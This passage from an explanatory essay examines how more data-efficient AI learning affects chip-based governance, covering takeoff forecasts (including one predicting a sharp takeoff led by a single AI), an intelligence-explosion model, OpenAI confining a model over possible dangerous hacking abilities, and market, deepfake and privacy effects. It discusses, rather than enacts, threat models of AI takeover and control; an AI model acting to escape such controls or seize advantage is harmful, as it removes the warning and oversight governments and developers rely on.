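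The LessWrong discussion *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) argues that even if language models never became much smarter than people, being a hundred times as fast could let them do theoretical research a hundred times as fast. Anyone who expects a slow rise in abilities therefore needs an additional reason, such as poor data efficiency. But reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has already produced world-class ability from a reasonable amount of human-made data. This reply is strongest in fields like mathematics, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and so far weaker for choosing research questions.

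### Would limits on chips still work?

Governments can restrict AI by limiting access to the chips it needs, which are easier to control than ideas or text. More efficient learning might weaken such limits, depending on how it's achieved. A method that needs less data can still need more chips, as the Slowrun contest showed. If future methods also need less data but more chips, limits on chips would matter more.

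Byrnes, by contrast, expects a brain-like algorithm that can learn on a single gaming graphics card. Limits on data centres wouldn't stop it. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that it would bring an extremely sharp takeoff, led by one AI, with no earlier period when people used weaker versions. Governments would then have little warning, and they couldn't use controls on large chip purchases to find out who was working on it.

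Chips would matter a great deal in the explosion that Forethought describes. Some software improvements work only in larger models with more data, and Forethought suggests that progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve r from 1.5 to 0.75 in the simple model, and the explosion would slow down instead of accelerating. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block" an explosion, a much stronger statement than any it makes about data. Chips also limit how many copies can run at once, even after training takes little compute.

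A rule that restricts one model may shift computation to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because of early signs that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise made up for about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by about 2%. A limit on a company's total chips would allow less of this shifting.

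### Who gains when data matters less

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, found that learning from less data only partly helps small companies catch up. It has an access effect, because more companies can reach a given level of performance, but it also has a performance effect, because companies that already have a lot of data get better results from it.

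Suppose the error rate of a system trained on d examples is 1/d^0.25, and a new method makes every example worth 16:

| Company | Errors before | Tasks between errors before | Errors after | Tasks between errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (10,000 examples) | 10% | 9 | 5% | 19 |
| Large (1 million examples) | 3.2% | 31 | 1.6% | 62 |

The small company now does as well as it would have with 160,000 examples. The gap in error rates has halved, but the large company's lead in tasks between errors has almost doubled. If customers want a system that averages 50 tasks without a mistake, only the large company can sell them one. It may also have more users, so the same improvement earns it more money. A market where the best product takes nearly all the sales wouldn't change, since the companies stay in the same order. Tucker and colleagues wrote before chatbots became a large business,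 but efficient learning still doesn't remove the advantages of having customers and existing products.

When AI systems need less data, criminals can use them more easily too. Tucker and colleagues mention a system that could make a fake video of a person from as few as 32 frames, whereas one that needed thousands of hours of footage would threaten few people. The same progress can improve defences, so the overall effect depends on whether attackers or defenders can adopt it faster.

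The effect on privacy is also uncertain. If companies can learn more from each record, they might collect more records. But under the error formula above, the next record would be worth only half as much as before, so they would have less reason to collect new ones. They would also be able to learn more about people from the records they already hold, and might be less willing to delete them.
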